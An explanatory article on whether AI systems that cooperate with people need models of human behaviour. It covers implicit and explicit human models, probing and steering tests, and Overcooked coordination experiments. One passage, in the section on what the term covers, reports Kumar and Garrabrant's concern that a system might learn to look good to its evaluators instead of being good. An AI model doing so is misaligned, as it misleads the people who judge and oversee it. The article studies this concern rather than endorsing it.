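# Human models in AI alignment: whether machines that cooperate with people must model human behaviour

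## What a human model is and when it is implicit

A human model is anything in an AI system that carries usable information about how people behave, what they want or how they judge. An explicit human model is a separate part that designers build and can query on its own. A system can also learn such information in training and use it even though nobody designed a part to hold it, in which case the human model is implicit. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether machines that work with people need human models and whether having them makes a machine safer or more dangerous.

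In a simple example from driving, one of Google's driverless cars came to a four-way stop, where every driver must stop and then take a turn, during a test in 2009. Its program waited for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward and the car could not get through, as Jeva Lange recounts in *Google's driverless cars follow all the traffic rules perfectly*. The program had the correct traffic rules but lacked information about what drivers do at a stop sign and how they respond to a car that sits still. Google later worked on making its cars drive more like people. According to Fortune (2015), this included creeping forward at stop signs to show other drivers which way the car was about to go. Cars from Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, now run a learned component whose outputs include predictions of other road users' behaviour, maps and the car's own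 possible paths, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025).

An agent is any person or program that acts, and its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but systems now more often learn one. The learned policy is usually a neural network, a large set of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between them. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, a reward function scores the outcomes numerically, and training shifts the policy towards actions that scored well. A self-driving car's score might rise as it makes progress along the road and fall steeply if it collides with something.

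Training still requires other drivers. In self-play, the agent trains against or alongside copies of itself, so no person need take part. Behaviour cloning uses recordings instead of a score, and trains the policy to predict what human drivers did in each recorded situation. In human feedback training, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people, or a second model fitted to their ratings, would rate highly. Information about people can therefore enter through the other agents in training, the data or the scores, though in self-play it may hardly enter at all.

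### What the term covers

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term "human model" broadly. It covers any model grounded in expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, as well as models of the processes that produce those expressions and attempts to imitate other parts of human thought or conduct.

The term "human model" covers several kinds of model. One kind predicts behaviour, such as whether the driver on the left will edge forward within the next second. Another describes what people want, which for the same driver might include getting to work, not denting the car, and how they trade one off against the other. A third predicts how people judge, such as the rating a passenger will give the ride afterwards. Any of these can be good while the others are bad. A forecast of someone's next move can be based on habit and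 contain nothing about their aims, and a passenger may give top marks to a ride without having noticed that the car nearly crashed.

Kumar and Garrabrant draw a slightly different distinction, between what people want on reflection, which they may not fully know themselves, and procedures for evaluating it, such as approval or what looks good to someone short of time. They class all human models with the procedures. Their example is a highly accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. On this view, a "model of what people want" is always an estimate from behaviour or judgement, and is liable to inherit the faults of either. Their worry that a system might learn to look good instead of being good comes from the gap between what people want and how it is evaluated.

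### Three designs

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a paper on human-robot interaction, describes three ways to build a robot car that shares a road with a human driver. Each assumes more about the driver than the one before.

In the model-free design, the robot learns a policy for its own driving by trial and error, and no part of the design predicts what the human will do.

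In the black-box design, the robot also learns a policy for the human. A neural network predicts what the human will do from the recent movements of both cars, the current state of the road and the robot's intended plan. The robot then searches for the plan that earns it the most reward, given that prediction. The network fits whatever regularities the recordings contain, with no built-in assumption that drivers have goals.

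The theory-of-mind design also claims that the driver acts to maximise a reward function of their own. Swamy and colleagues write this function as a weighted sum, r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …, where each φ measures something a driver might care about (distance from other cars, position in the lane, forward progress, a smooth ride, staying on the road) and each θ is how much they care about it. The robot has to learn only the weights, which it does by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from recorded behaviour the rewards that would make that behaviour sensible. To predict the driver, the robot computes the plan that would maximise r. But the driver's best plan depends on the robot's, which depends on the driver's. Swamy and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that the human can see what the robot is about to do, and they admit that this is a very strong assumption.

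The two designs with a human model differ only in where the prediction comes from, and they plan in the same way. The source of the prediction greatly affects how much data a design needs. In a simulated merge, the theory-of-mind design needed the least.

### Why "no separate model" does not mean "no model"

The model-free robot can still contain information about human drivers, even though no part of it forecasts what they will do. Suppose it trains among people and learns to pull out when the car opposite brakes early and to hold back when that car keeps creeping. These responses are useful only because of how people drive. The same robot trained among drivers with other habits would learn a different policy. Swamy and colleagues remark that a model-free agent "implicitly learns what it needs to know about the world", which on a road includes people.

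*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey by Stefano Albrecht and Peter Stone, gives an example of an implicit model from game-playing. A program can hold several expert policies, each the best reply to a particular opponent. The program never has to predict a move, but each policy encodes something about how that opponent behaves. The survey also explains that making a model explicit lets different planning methods share it and lets people inspect it directly.

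A current example of an explicit human model is ReD (Reference Driver), which Waymo (2026) describes as a simulation of a careful and competent human driver. It updates its beliefs as a situation develops, tracks uncertainty about what other road users intend, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo uses it as a benchmark for how its own cars avoid crashes. Engineers would struggle to extract an implicit model from a policy and use it this way.

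### Three tests for an implicit model

By a strict standard, a system has an implicit human model if a researcher can read information about human behaviour out of it, that information affects what the system does, and the information holds for people outside the training data. Counting any trace of human behaviour as a model would make the term far too broad. In *Use and usability*, a review of how different sciences talk about internal representations, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe that on the loosest usage your heart rate represents your excitement, because the two vary together.

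The requirements of reading out and of use are close to two conditions that Harding proposes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), that a network's activity must bear information about a property and that the network must use that information in its task. Harding adds that the activity should be capable of misrepresenting the property, which helps to explain errors. The requirement about new people excludes memorisation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say the program had a model of the game. It would be equally unhelpful to say that a program had a human model if it only had a table of how forty particular commuters drive.

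Researchers use a linear probe to read information out of a network. The activity in one layer at any moment is a list of numbers, perhaps several thousand of them. The researcher collects many such lists, labels each with the fact of interest (say, whether the other driver went on to give way), fits a weight to every number so that the weighted sum predicts the label, and then tests the probe on fresh examples. The probe has to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the answer itself. Baker and colleagues give the example of the signals leaving the retina, which contain the identity of the object in view, but not in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Li and colleagues add a control, which is to run the same kind of probe on the system's raw input. If it does equally well there, the information was already in the input in that form, and training has added nothing.

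A probe can read a property from a system's internal activity even if the system never uses that property. For example, half of a layer's numbers might hold the other driver's intention while all later computation uses only the remaining half. Because a probe can weight thousands of numbers, some combination of them will often track a simple fact that the system ignores. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's internal activity and measured the effect on its behaviour. They concluded that a probe's accuracy in reading a property does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

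Evidence that a system uses what a probe found has to come from intervening on the system, usually by steering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a family of methods that find a direction for steering by contrasting inputs. In the simplest version, the researcher shows the network scenes with drivers who yield and scenes with drivers who push in, then subtracts the average activity for the first set from the average for the second. Adding some of that difference while the system runs should make the car act as though it faced a pushier driver, although the scene is the same. If the car's behaviour doesn't change, or changes just as much for a random direction of the same size, the test gives no evidence that the system uses what the probe found.

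A small network from 2017 shows how the tests work together. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a network of 4,096 units trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. A linear readout could separate favourable from unfavourable text, and a single unit carried almost all of the signal. When the researchers overwrote that unit's value, the tone of the text that the network generated changed accordingly. A readout fitted to the network's activity also worked on text by other writers. It reached 91.8% on a standard collection of labelled sentences, where the previous best was 90.2%, though the network did worse the less a text resembled a review. Li and colleagues describe the unit as a model of the writer's state of mind. They also mention a later paper that questioned the unit's role in prediction, but they find its results unclear. The unit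 is a very simple human model, with one number for one feeling, but nobody designed it into the network.

### Hard cases

A thermostat does not seem to have a human model, because its setting supports no inference about what new people want. The setting does record something that one person wants, anyone can read it off the dial, and it controls the heating. But if somebody who likes a cooler room moves in, a dial set to 20 degrees stays there until they turn it.

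A fixed rule for giving way is closer to the boundary between having a human model and lacking one. The engineers who wrote the rule for the four-way stop assumed that drivers stop at stop signs, but a rule like "wait until the others have stopped" contains nothing that represents what the driver opposite is about to do. If the engineers measured the gaps local drivers leave and wrote a two-second minimum into the rule, that number would carry information about people and affect how the car drives. How well it generalises would depend on where the car is driven. An expert quoted by Jeva Lange wanted driverless cars to be aggressive in the right amount, and added that "the right amount depends on the culture". The two-second rule is probably best described as a crude and brittle human model.

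Garrabrant has used Go as an example of a skill that a machine can acquire without modelling humans. That seems right for a program that trains purely by self-play, since it learns without human opponents or records of human games. A careless probe could still suggest that the program models people. Strong programs and strong human players often choose the same moves because those moves win, so a probe fitted to human games would predict human moves from the program's activity better than chance, even though the information it picked up would be about Go. Evidence of a human model would have to involve the ways people depart from good play, such as their typical blunders. Self-play does not train a program to predict these. Some trace of people may remain, though, since Kumar and Garrabrant note that abstract puzzles still carry some information about whoever designed them.

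When a language model is trained on human text, nearly all of its training data is something a person chose to write. Kumar and Garrabrant expect such a system to be much more likely to form human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. But reading out a human model is almost too easy here, because a language model's output is already a forecast of human writing. Li and colleagues call a model "emergent" only if no equally simple readout could get it from the output. A more informative test is therefore whether the network's activity contains information that can't be read from the next word, such as what the writer believes, and whether steering that information changes the reply. The answer may vary within one system, since Li and colleagues suspect that the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems is models that operate in some contexts and not in others.

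### A matter of degree

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argued in 2021 that dividing systems into those that model humans and those that don't leads people to say false things, and that a scale, such as 0 to 10, would be better. He thought a system's place on the scale depends mainly on the task people train it for, and much less on where the feedback comes from. He came to accept, though, that feedback on how a system reached its answer carries more information about people than feedback on the answer alone. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people by ten for a system that does physics (he said he had made the number up), but add 1% for one that does marketing, because marketing is already largely about people.

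Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, is an obvious candidate for measuring how much a system models humans. If P is what people do and S is the internal state of the system, then I(S; P) = H(P) − H(P | S), which is the uncertainty about people's behaviour minus the uncertainty that remains once you know S. Garrabrant thinks about human modelling in roughly these terms, but has cautioned that mutual information should not be used to decide whether a system models humans.

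Mutual information includes information in a form that nothing in the system can use, like the object's identity in the signals from the retina. It would also score the Go program too highly, because the program and human players have adapted to the same game. One possible fix is to count only what remains after allowing for background facts such as the rules of Go or the laws of physics. But people are part of the physical world, so a long enough list of background facts would also account for their behaviour. Garrabrant guessed that the right notion would be something like "logical mutual information", a concept he said nobody had yet invented.

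## Why cooperation depends on what the partner will do

How best to measure a human model matters more if machines need one. The most direct case that they do comes from shared tasks, in which a machine and a person work towards the same result. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, made the case with two small games and then tested it in a simulated kitchen. Their argument has roughly four steps:

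1. In a shared task, the machine's best action depends on what its partner will do.
2. People do not act optimally, and they do not act like copies of the machine.
3. So a machine that plans for an optimal partner, or for a copy of itself, will sometimes choose badly when its partner is a person.
4. So the machine needs a more accurate expectation of what people do.

The argument concerns tasks in which one partner's actions change the value of the other's. Not every shared job is like this. If two cooks work in separate kitchens and only add up their soups at the end of the day, neither has to know anything about the other. Most of the dispute is about the argument's last step, that the machine must therefore model human behaviour, because it might instead find a way of acting that works tolerably well with anybody.

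### Two game trees

In both of Carroll and colleagues' games, the machine chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right. The first game is competitive, so the person wants the machine's score to be as low as possible, and the machine plans for the reply that would leave it with the fewest points. It goes right, expecting the person to reply left and leave it with 3 points. If the person replies right by mistake, the machine gets 7. The machine's wrong prediction does it no harm, because an opponent's mistake can only raise its score above what it had planned for.

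The second is a common-payoff game, in which both players receive the same score. The machine goes left because an optimal partner would then pick the branch worth 8. If the person picks the other branch, both players get 1.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the study, argues in a companion post, *Human-AI Collaboration*, that self-play in a competitive game should push a policy towards minimax play, which guarantees a certain score whatever the opponent does. Self-play in a cooperative game gives no such guarantee. This may be why programs that had never played against a person in training could still beat experts at Go and StarCraft, and why that success is little evidence of how well they would work with people.

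Suppose the machine also had a safe option (not in the original game) worth 3 points whatever the person does. Let p be the probability that the person plays along with the risky move. The risky move is then worth

8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p,

which is more than 3 only if p is above 2/7, or about 29%. A machine that treats its partner as a copy of itself in effect sets p to 1 and always takes the risk. One that plans for the worst sets p to 0 and always takes the 3 points. With a person who plays along nine times in ten, the risky move is worth 7.3, so the cautious machine gives up 4.3 points a game. With a person who plays along one time in five, it is worth 2.4, and the bold machine loses 0.6.

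The machine's estimate doesn't have to be precise, since the best move is the same at 0.3 as at 0.95. Telling partners apart can still raise its score. If half of all partners always cooperate and the other half never do, a machine that treats everyone as average will take the risk and score 4.5 on average. A machine that could recognise which kind of partner it had would score 8 with half of them and 3 with the rest, an average of 5.5.

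### Acting as if

The best choice in this game depends on what the player expects the person to do. Taking the risk makes sense if the player thinks p is at least 2/7, and the safe option makes sense if the player thinks it is at most 2/7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* proves more generally that an option is a best reply to some belief about the other players unless another option, or a random mixture of options, does better whatever they do. Almost any sensible choice can therefore be justified by some belief about the partner.

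But a machine can act as if it has a belief without having one. A machine hard-wired to make the risky move makes the same bet as one that has watched thousands of people play. Philosophers have a similar dispute about human beliefs. Zynda (2000) points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that, according to the theorems of expected utility theory, anyone with suitably orderly preferences can be represented as having subjective probabilities. The same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, so a person who can be represented as having those probabilities may not actually have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges the gap, but suggests that inference to the best explanation favours treating the derived beliefs as the real ones. That argument is reasonable for a person whose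 choices across hundreds of different gambles all fit one set of probabilities, but it fails for the hard-wired machine, because the wiring already explains everything the machine does.

The example shows that a machine's results depend on how well its choices suit the people it meets, and that a badly chosen fixed assumption loses points. It does not show that a successful machine contains information about people, because an engineer may have known that most people play along and wired the machine accordingly, or may just have been lucky. The argument that the machine contains such information is stronger if it has to take the risk with some people and play safe with others, because something inside it must then respond to the difference. Several theorems are attempts to specify when this kind of competence requires a model.

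A commenter on Shah's post raised a related objection, that a really good strategy might be to learn nothing about humans and adapt to whichever player turns up. Shah answered that the more kinds of partner a machine has to cope with, the less it can coordinate with any of them. For example, two people who have to say the same word, "Heads" or "Tails", without conferring can probably manage it, but nobody can do so with an arbitrary agent. He added that a machine which updates on what its partner does is learning about humans. The commenter replied that such a machine need not form a broad model of people, or even separate a person from their phone and car, and that its programmers could not easily access what it had learned. Shah then agreed that AI systems will probably one day just cooperate well with whatever is around them, though he expected that by then they would have a good concept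 of "human". He came close to giving up the claim that cooperation needs an explicit human model, but still predicted an implicit one.

### People are not weakened machines

The mistakes people make differ from those of a weakened machine. Online chess platforms have long offered weakened engines as opponents for ordinary players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared human players' moves with those of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, when it could search only a limited number of moves ahead. Every limited version matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones, so although limiting the search made the engine beatable, it did not make it play like a beginner. At a search depth of 15, for example, Stockfish matched the moves of players rated 1900 five percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100.

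Cooperation can also fail when the partner makes no mistakes. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players give each other hints about cards. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that trained together and learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. No person would immediately understand this, however well they played, because the code is arbitrary. A machine that assumes its partner is a copy of itself is therefore making a different error from one that assumes its partner plays optimally.

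### The kitchen experiment

Carroll and colleagues based their test on Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. In their simplified version, two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps.

Coordination can break down when a machine plans for an optimal partner. Say the person is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the machine faces a pot that is not yet full. The fastest plan is for the person to turn round and fetch an onion while the machine serves the soup, but the person looks about to pick up a dish. The machine will keep heading towards its own dishes, and nobody will fetch the onion.

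The researchers designed five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook does better by doing the jobs nearest to them. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop in which the two have to get past each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the best method is to pass onions across a counter instead of walking round with them, but players don't always notice this.

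For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people (12 for Forced Coordination), after discarding games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. They split the games in half and used behaviour cloning to train a separate model of the players on each half. One model became a training partner, and the other became the proxy human, a stand-in for a person in tests. Both models were crude and sometimes walked into the other cook repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made them act at random after three steps on the same spot. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the models played much worse than an average person.

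One set of agents trained by self-play, and another by population-based training, in which three agents practised together and an altered copy of the best repeatedly replaced the worst. The human-aware agent learned by reinforcement learning with the cloned model as its partner. In most kitchens it started in self-play and gradually switched to the cloned model, because agents that had a competent partner from the start tended to let the partner do the cooking. The researchers also trained a reference agent with the proxy human itself, to see what an agent with the right partner model could achieve.

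The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even the cloned model playing as the agent. The human-aware agent beat them and came closer to the reference agent. Some drop in score was inevitable because the proxy human was a worse cook than a machine, but that can't explain the whole loss, since the reference agent scored far higher with the same partner.

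The researchers offer some tentative observations about why. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited for the person to deliver the soup from it while the person was busy filling the bottom pot. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if traffic would move in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots. It tended to let the person choose the route when it was carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when it was carrying a plate to collect a soup.

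The cloned model was an explicit human model, but it was present only in training. The human-aware agent in the tests was an ordinary policy, so anything it had learned about people was implicit, and Carroll and colleagues did not probe for it. They did check how well each agent's policy would have predicted what people did, and the self-play agents' policies predicted badly. They conclude that such agents are "effectively using a bad model of the human". But this is the as-if reading again, because nothing in a self-play agent uses its policy to predict people.

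In two of the kitchens, the researchers also tried planners, which search through possible future moves. Having a human model helped a planner only if the model was accurate. A planner that assumed optimal teamwork did badly with the proxy human because the proxy moved much more slowly than predicted. A planner with an exact copy of the proxy's policy did much better. But when the researchers gave the planner the other cloned model, made from different games by similar players, it often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game. These loops could continue indefinitely because the researchers had removed all randomness from the agents' choices to keep the search manageable.

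### Sixty real people

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. Teams with the human-aware agent scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as teams with the better alternative in the other two. The overall difference between agent types was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), as were the human-aware agent's advantages over self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). The effect was weaker than with the proxy human.

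The result also depended on which games were counted. After reviewing the recordings, the researchers removed 41 games. Some were incomplete or had an idle player. In many others the participants, who knew their partner was a machine, seemed more interested in obstructing it than in making soup. With the uncooperative games put back, the overall result fell to F(2,250) = 4.10, and the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). It isn't obvious which analysis is right, since machines will meet people who obstruct them out of curiosity.

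Carroll and colleagues suspect that the effect shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always carried soup to the hatch by the same route, even if the person was standing in the way. People learned to keep clear. The proxy human couldn't learn, so the self-play agents did worse with it than with real people. The human-aware agent gained less from people's flexibility because it had trained with a partner that never changed. The experiment with the proxy human therefore probably overstates how much a human model helps.

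### Knowledge of people or just more variety?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation. The cloned model behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with it may have helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations. In that case, the partner's resemblance to a person would not matter. They thought this unlikely because population-based training also provides variety and did no better, and because planners can cope with any situation but showed the same broad pattern. But they conceded that reinforcement learning across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

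In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in the same five kitchens. They trained ten agents separately by self-play. For a second group, they occasionally let the agents play one another, saved snapshots of those games, and used the snapshots as starting points for further self-play. No agent trained with a different partner, so the agents could not develop shared habits. They only saw more of the situations a stranger might create. The table gives the mean scores.

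| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with a stranger | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, the agents had lost almost no performance when paired with strangers. In the other three, training from varied starts recovered much of the loss, and in Forced Coordination nearly all of it. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate well with a partner never met in training. They also found that the agents Carroll and colleagues had released, including the human-aware ones, could fail if a person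 did something as simple as leaving plates on several counters. The agents would stand in a corner, or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

This is a serious problem for the 2019 experiment as evidence that machines need to know about people in particular, but it doesn't settle the matter. The strangers were all other self-play programs, which had different habits, but none was a slow or distracted human. Later methods that use no human data have applied the rival explanation with human partners. Gessler and colleagues also built a harder version of the game, in which a cook may not know the recipe. In tests without people, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that the best scores in this version now come from policies that language models write as program code. Some of these policies model the partner's responses.

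Extra variety in training can't explain the evidence from team chess. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired strong engines with Maia, a program trained to imitate amateur players. In one version of the game, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. Leela, an engine trained by self-play, led one team. The other team's leader used Leela's evaluations of positions, but looked two moves ahead and allowed for the chance that a weak player would make those moves. That team took about 66% of the points, although its leader scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. The leader had no additional training, so its advantage must have come from the information it had about the other players.

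The strong partner's model also covered the weak player on the opposing team, so some of the advantage may have come from setting traps rather than from cooperation. But in a second version, the strong partner named a type of piece and the weak partner chose the move. The strong partner then needed a model only of its own teammate, and its team still scored above 50%. The main limitation is that these models were exact, because the teammate was a program that the engine could consult, and nobody has an exact model of a person.

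### Later kitchen tests with people

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a rebuilt Cramped Room, in which 23 people each played 20 rounds with a self-play agent. The agent delivered about 7.5 dishes a round with a copy of itself and substantially fewer with people, as in 2019. Human-machine teams did not improve over the 20 rounds, while 18 pairs of people improved steadily. One likely reason is that the agent could do most of the cooking alone, which would hide anything its partners learned. Gessler and colleagues had found that self-play agents do almost as well in this kitchen with unfamiliar programs as with copies of themselves, so the drop seems to have something to do with people. But people may simply be slower, which the experiment could not rule out because it had no human-aware agent for comparison.

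Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether predicting the partner helps, in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*. They had a language model write an Overcooked policy as a set of if-then rules. One part predicts what the partner will do, and another uses the prediction to choose an action. If the partner looks likely to serve a finished soup, for example, the agent starts preparing onions for the next one. They compared this policy with a version in which the language model wrote the predictions but the action rules did not use them, and with another that had no predictions. With real people, the full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens and the version without predictions had the lowest, though not every difference was statistically significant.

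When the partners were programs, the version without predictions again scored lowest in all ten combinations of kitchen and role. But in six of them, the agent did better when its action rules ignored the predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that acting on a prediction may be less reliable when the partner is hard to predict. The results also suggest that part of the benefit has little to do with people, since the rules improved just from having the language model reason about a partner while writing them.

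## Cooperating with people without learning from human data

Carroll and colleagues trained their human-aware agent with a partner cloned from recorded games. Collecting these recordings is slow and expensive and can raise privacy concerns, so several teams have tried to train agents that cooperate with strangers without using any. Their results bear on the claim that a machine needs recordings of people to work well with them, and on a weaker claim easily confused with it, that the machine needs information from some source about how partners differ.

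### Partners at different skill levels

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and saved three copies of each: one before any training, one from the point where it earned half its final score, and one from the end. Agents trained separately settle on different habits, such as which side to take when two cooks meet head-on, and the three copies of each agent differ in skill. In the second stage, a new agent trained with partners drawn from all 96 copies. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent could raise its score only by adjusting to whichever partner it had.

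The agent needed training partners with a range of skill. With a proxy human, the new agent's team delivered 10.6 soups a game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained only with the finished copies. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. One likely reason is that people in these games spend much of their time standing still, which fully trained self-play partners almost never do. An agent that has trained only with those partners has no practice at working around someone who isn't moving.

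The researchers then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with self-play agents, population-trained agents or an agent trained with a model cloned from human play (p < .001 in each case). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. Where a kitchen had two pots, it used them about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

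This is direct evidence against the claim that recordings are necessary, but the comparison somewhat favoured the new method. Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the cloned training partner, while Carroll and colleagues had about 16 games for most kitchens. An agent trained with a better human model might have been a stronger rival. The project also used some human data indirectly, because the proxy human was one of the test partners used to choose which agents to try with people.

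### A partner who prefers tomatoes

Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool had learned by maximising the game's score, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the cooks can serve soup made from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the quicker way to score. All the partners in the pool learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the agent trained with them. When a partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

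Their remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives the training partners preferences of their own:

1. The designers list events that a cook might care about, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and draw a random weight for each. The partner's hidden reward adds up the weights of the events that happen.
2. Two agents train together. One maximises the hidden reward, and the other maximises the game's score without seeing the hidden reward.
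3. After many such draws, the designers count how often each partner triggers each event, and keep a set of partners whose counts differ widely.
4. The final agent trains with a pool in which half the partners have hidden preferences and half play for the game's score.

The hidden reward is a weighted sum like the one in the theory-of-mind design for a robot car, but nobody estimates the weights from a real person. The method assumes that people have preferences over these events and prepares the agent for many possible combinations.

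Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy a person might follow, there is some hidden reward under which the policy is an equilibrium choice. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a hidden reward that is always zero makes all policies equally good and so fits any person without predicting what they will do. The theorem also leaves out people who adapt to their partner. In practice, a lot depends on the list of events, which the designers have to write using their own knowledge of what cooks might care about.

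The method produced a very large gain in the case it was built for. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, its agent scored 277.9, while three agents from pools without hidden preferences scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The researchers had checked that none of the scripted partners matched a policy in the training pool.

Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, then played with the agents. In Distant Tomato, the new agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times on average, and the other three agents never did. It also did about as well as the others with people who cooked onions, scoring 340 against their 325 to 344. In two of the three kitchens that had only onions, however, all the agents scored about the same with people, so hidden preferences matter mainly in tasks that give people options to choose between.

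### Training in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead of the partner. They illustrate the idea with a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents learn a fixed routine, such as "I go up and you go down", which fails with a new partner who also goes up. A Fictitious Co-Play agent learns to take whichever square the other leaves free, but it fails if the squares move.

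The researchers' agent trained only with copies of itself, but the squares and starting positions changed in every game. A habit like "go up" is useless if the square might be anywhere, so training favours rules based on the positions of the squares and the other agent. The agent scored 0.931 with strangers in the original layout, which it had never seen. A perfectly adaptive agent would score 0.955.

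For Overcooked, they wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and they kept the five standard kitchens out of training. The generator reused the wall plans of those five, so the test kitchens were new to the agent but resembled some it could have trained in. In another 100 unfamiliar kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen, including the Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored zero.

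Eighty people then played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The agent trained across kitchens scored significantly higher with them than Fictitious Co-Play did, even though Fictitious Co-Play had practised in the test kitchens and it had not. The agent trained across kitchens scored lower than E3T, an older method that makes the training partner act partly at random and trains a separate network to predict what the partner will do. E3T had also practised in the test kitchens, so the comparison doesn't show how much prediction helped. People still rated the agent trained across kitchens as less frustrating and more adaptive than E3T, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that keeping out of the other cook's way is a general norm that helps in almost any kitchen. They add that an agent that follows people's lead will score lower when people lead it badly.

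### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues tried combining variety in partners with variety in environments, but did not get good results with standard networks. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the combination work with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play, described in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

The first stage trained partners by self-play across many generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late copies of each. The partners still developed different habits. In one corner of Coordination Ring, for example, some set off clockwise with an onion and others anticlockwise. In the second stage, a new agent trained with frozen copies of six of these partners, again across many kitchens.

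The new agent also had an extra task, which was to predict the next state of the game. One part of its network compresses everything the agent has seen so far into a list of numbers, z. A second part uses z to choose the agent's action, a. A third uses z and a to predict the next state, s′, and training penalises it by

L = −log p(s′ | z, a),

which is large when the network gave a low probability to what actually happened. The training objective is the game's score minus a multiple of L, so z has to be useful for both acting and predicting.

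This pushes the agent to predict its partner because the next state depends on what both cooks do. The agent knows its own action, and it can learn the rules of the kitchen, which are the same in every game. The partner's action is then the only thing left to predict. In symbols, with b standing for the partner's possible actions,

p(s′ | z, a) = Σ p(b | z) · p(s′ | current state, a, b).

Suppose the partner is standing at a pot with an onion. If the agent gives even odds that the partner will put the onion in, its average penalty is 0.69. If it has correctly learned that such partners do so nine times out of ten, the penalty falls to 0.33, a reduction it could not achieve by learning more about pots.

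The penalty gives the agent only a limited incentive to model its partner. Standing still and walking into a wall produce the same next state, so the agent has no reason to tell them apart. It may also do well enough with a prediction suited to the average partner. But a novice and an expert act differently in the same position, so an agent that works out which one it is working with can reduce its penalty further.

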